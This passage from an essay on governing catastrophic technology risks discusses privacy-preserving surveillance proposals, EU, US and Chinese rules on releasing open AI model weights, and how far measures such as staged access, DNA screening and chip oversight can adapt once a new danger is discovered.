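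Garfinkel, in *The Future of Surveillance*, wants to avoid both unaccountable government surveillance and surveillance too limited to prevent a disaster. Nielsen asks whether a system, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance, could be designed to avoid both. It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. He uses "provable" to mean very strongly guaranteed. Some guarantees might be mathematical proofs, but others would have to be practical safeguards, because nobody can prove how officials will behave.

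Nielsen prefers this goal to provably safe AI because safe designs help only if everyone who builds powerful AI uses them. He is encouraged that past surveillance systems left obvious room for improvement, since they had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple and similar companies seem to have done with information that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could never have collected.

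SecureDNA, a free screening system, shows what narrow, privacy-preserving monitoring might look like. It uses cryptography to check DNA orders without revealing the customer's sequence. But it only has to compare sequences, whereas a system that looked for any preparation for mass murder would need to collect and interpret far more information about people's lives.

Nielsen hasn't designed such a system and says the details need much more work. His comparison with Apple is also weaker than it looks, because Apple can't imprison its customers and is subject to laws and courts that a government with total surveillance might be able to ignore. Safeguards that satisfied today's public would also have to survive later governments that wanted to remove them. Nielsen is uneasy about how much power technological solutions give to the people who build them.

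### Current law on open weights

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties if their developers publish the weights and information about the models' design and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, whether or not they publish the weights. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

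The EU already has a simple form of tiered release, although it doesn't forbid publishing the weights of a high-risk model outright. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 acknowledges that such a model is hard to monitor after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it therefore asks developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to other companies that use the model.

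The United States has no federal law that makes developers pass a safety test before they publish weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a similar New York law takes effect a year later.

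American courts might also limit any stricter system. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The *Progressive* case showed how difficult it can be to suppress even information about hydrogen bombs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

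China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules mainly aim to control content and protect intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on the particular dangers of advanced AI. This began to change on 16 October 2026, when the government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models that need 10^26 computing operations, have at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or rank among the world's top ten. Customers abroad could still use certain models through a company's website or servers. The public had until 15 November to comment.

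The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This requirement took effect immediately. What counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a metal. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class, which would put it above the proposed size limit, but about a week after the draft appeared the company still planned to publish the weights. If the final rules treat publication as an export, China could end up with tighter control over its strongest open-weight models than the United States has. However, China may want to keep valuable technology at home as much as to prevent misuse, in which case it could approve a dangerous model that had little commercial value.

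### Protection against a hazard nobody has foreseen

Most of these measures depend on a list of known dangers. Before the scientists' warning of December 2024, for example, an evaluator would have had little reason to test whether a model could help someone make mirror bacteria. The measures also differ in whether anyone can correct them after a new danger is discovered.

| Measure | What people need to know beforehand | Can they correct it later? |
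|---|---|---|
| Openness by type | Which information is dangerous | Not for what they have published |
| Release by tested risk | Which dangers to test for | Not once the weights are public |
| Staged access | Which requests to refuse | Yes, while the company controls the model |
| Data filtering | Which knowledge to remove | Not in copies already published |
| DNA screening | Which sequences are dangerous | Yes, if suppliers update their lists |
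| Chip oversight | How much computing is dangerous | Partly, but not for small computers |
| Surveillance | Which things or actions to watch | Yes, if the system already exists |

Being able to correct a model after release matters because the first person to find a new danger will probably be honest. If one user in a million is malicious and all users are equally likely to find the danger, the odds are a million to one that an honest person finds it first. Malicious users would search harder, so the real odds would be worse, but they might still be good. An honest discoverer could privately warn the companies that run the leading models, which could block similar requests within days. If the model's weights were public, everyone else could keep using it to search for the danger.

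Staged access is therefore the most adaptable way to share advanced models, provided companies can safely receive such warnings and act on them. It would still fail if a malicious user made the discovery first, or if an honest user published it. Limits on computing power might help in those cases by keeping the most capable systems away from most people, even if nobody knew what those systems could discover. General defences such as clean indoor air might also help.

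Surveillance can prevent only the dangers that people know to look for. In Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons, an official who saw someone connect a battery to a piece of metal would have had no reason to intervene until physicists understood the danger. A system that was already running could start looking for this as soon as somebody recognised the danger, but building one might take years. Bostrom therefore thinks that in some cases the system would have to exist before the dangerous technology does. In those cases, people would have to accept constant surveillance before anyone could show that the danger was real.
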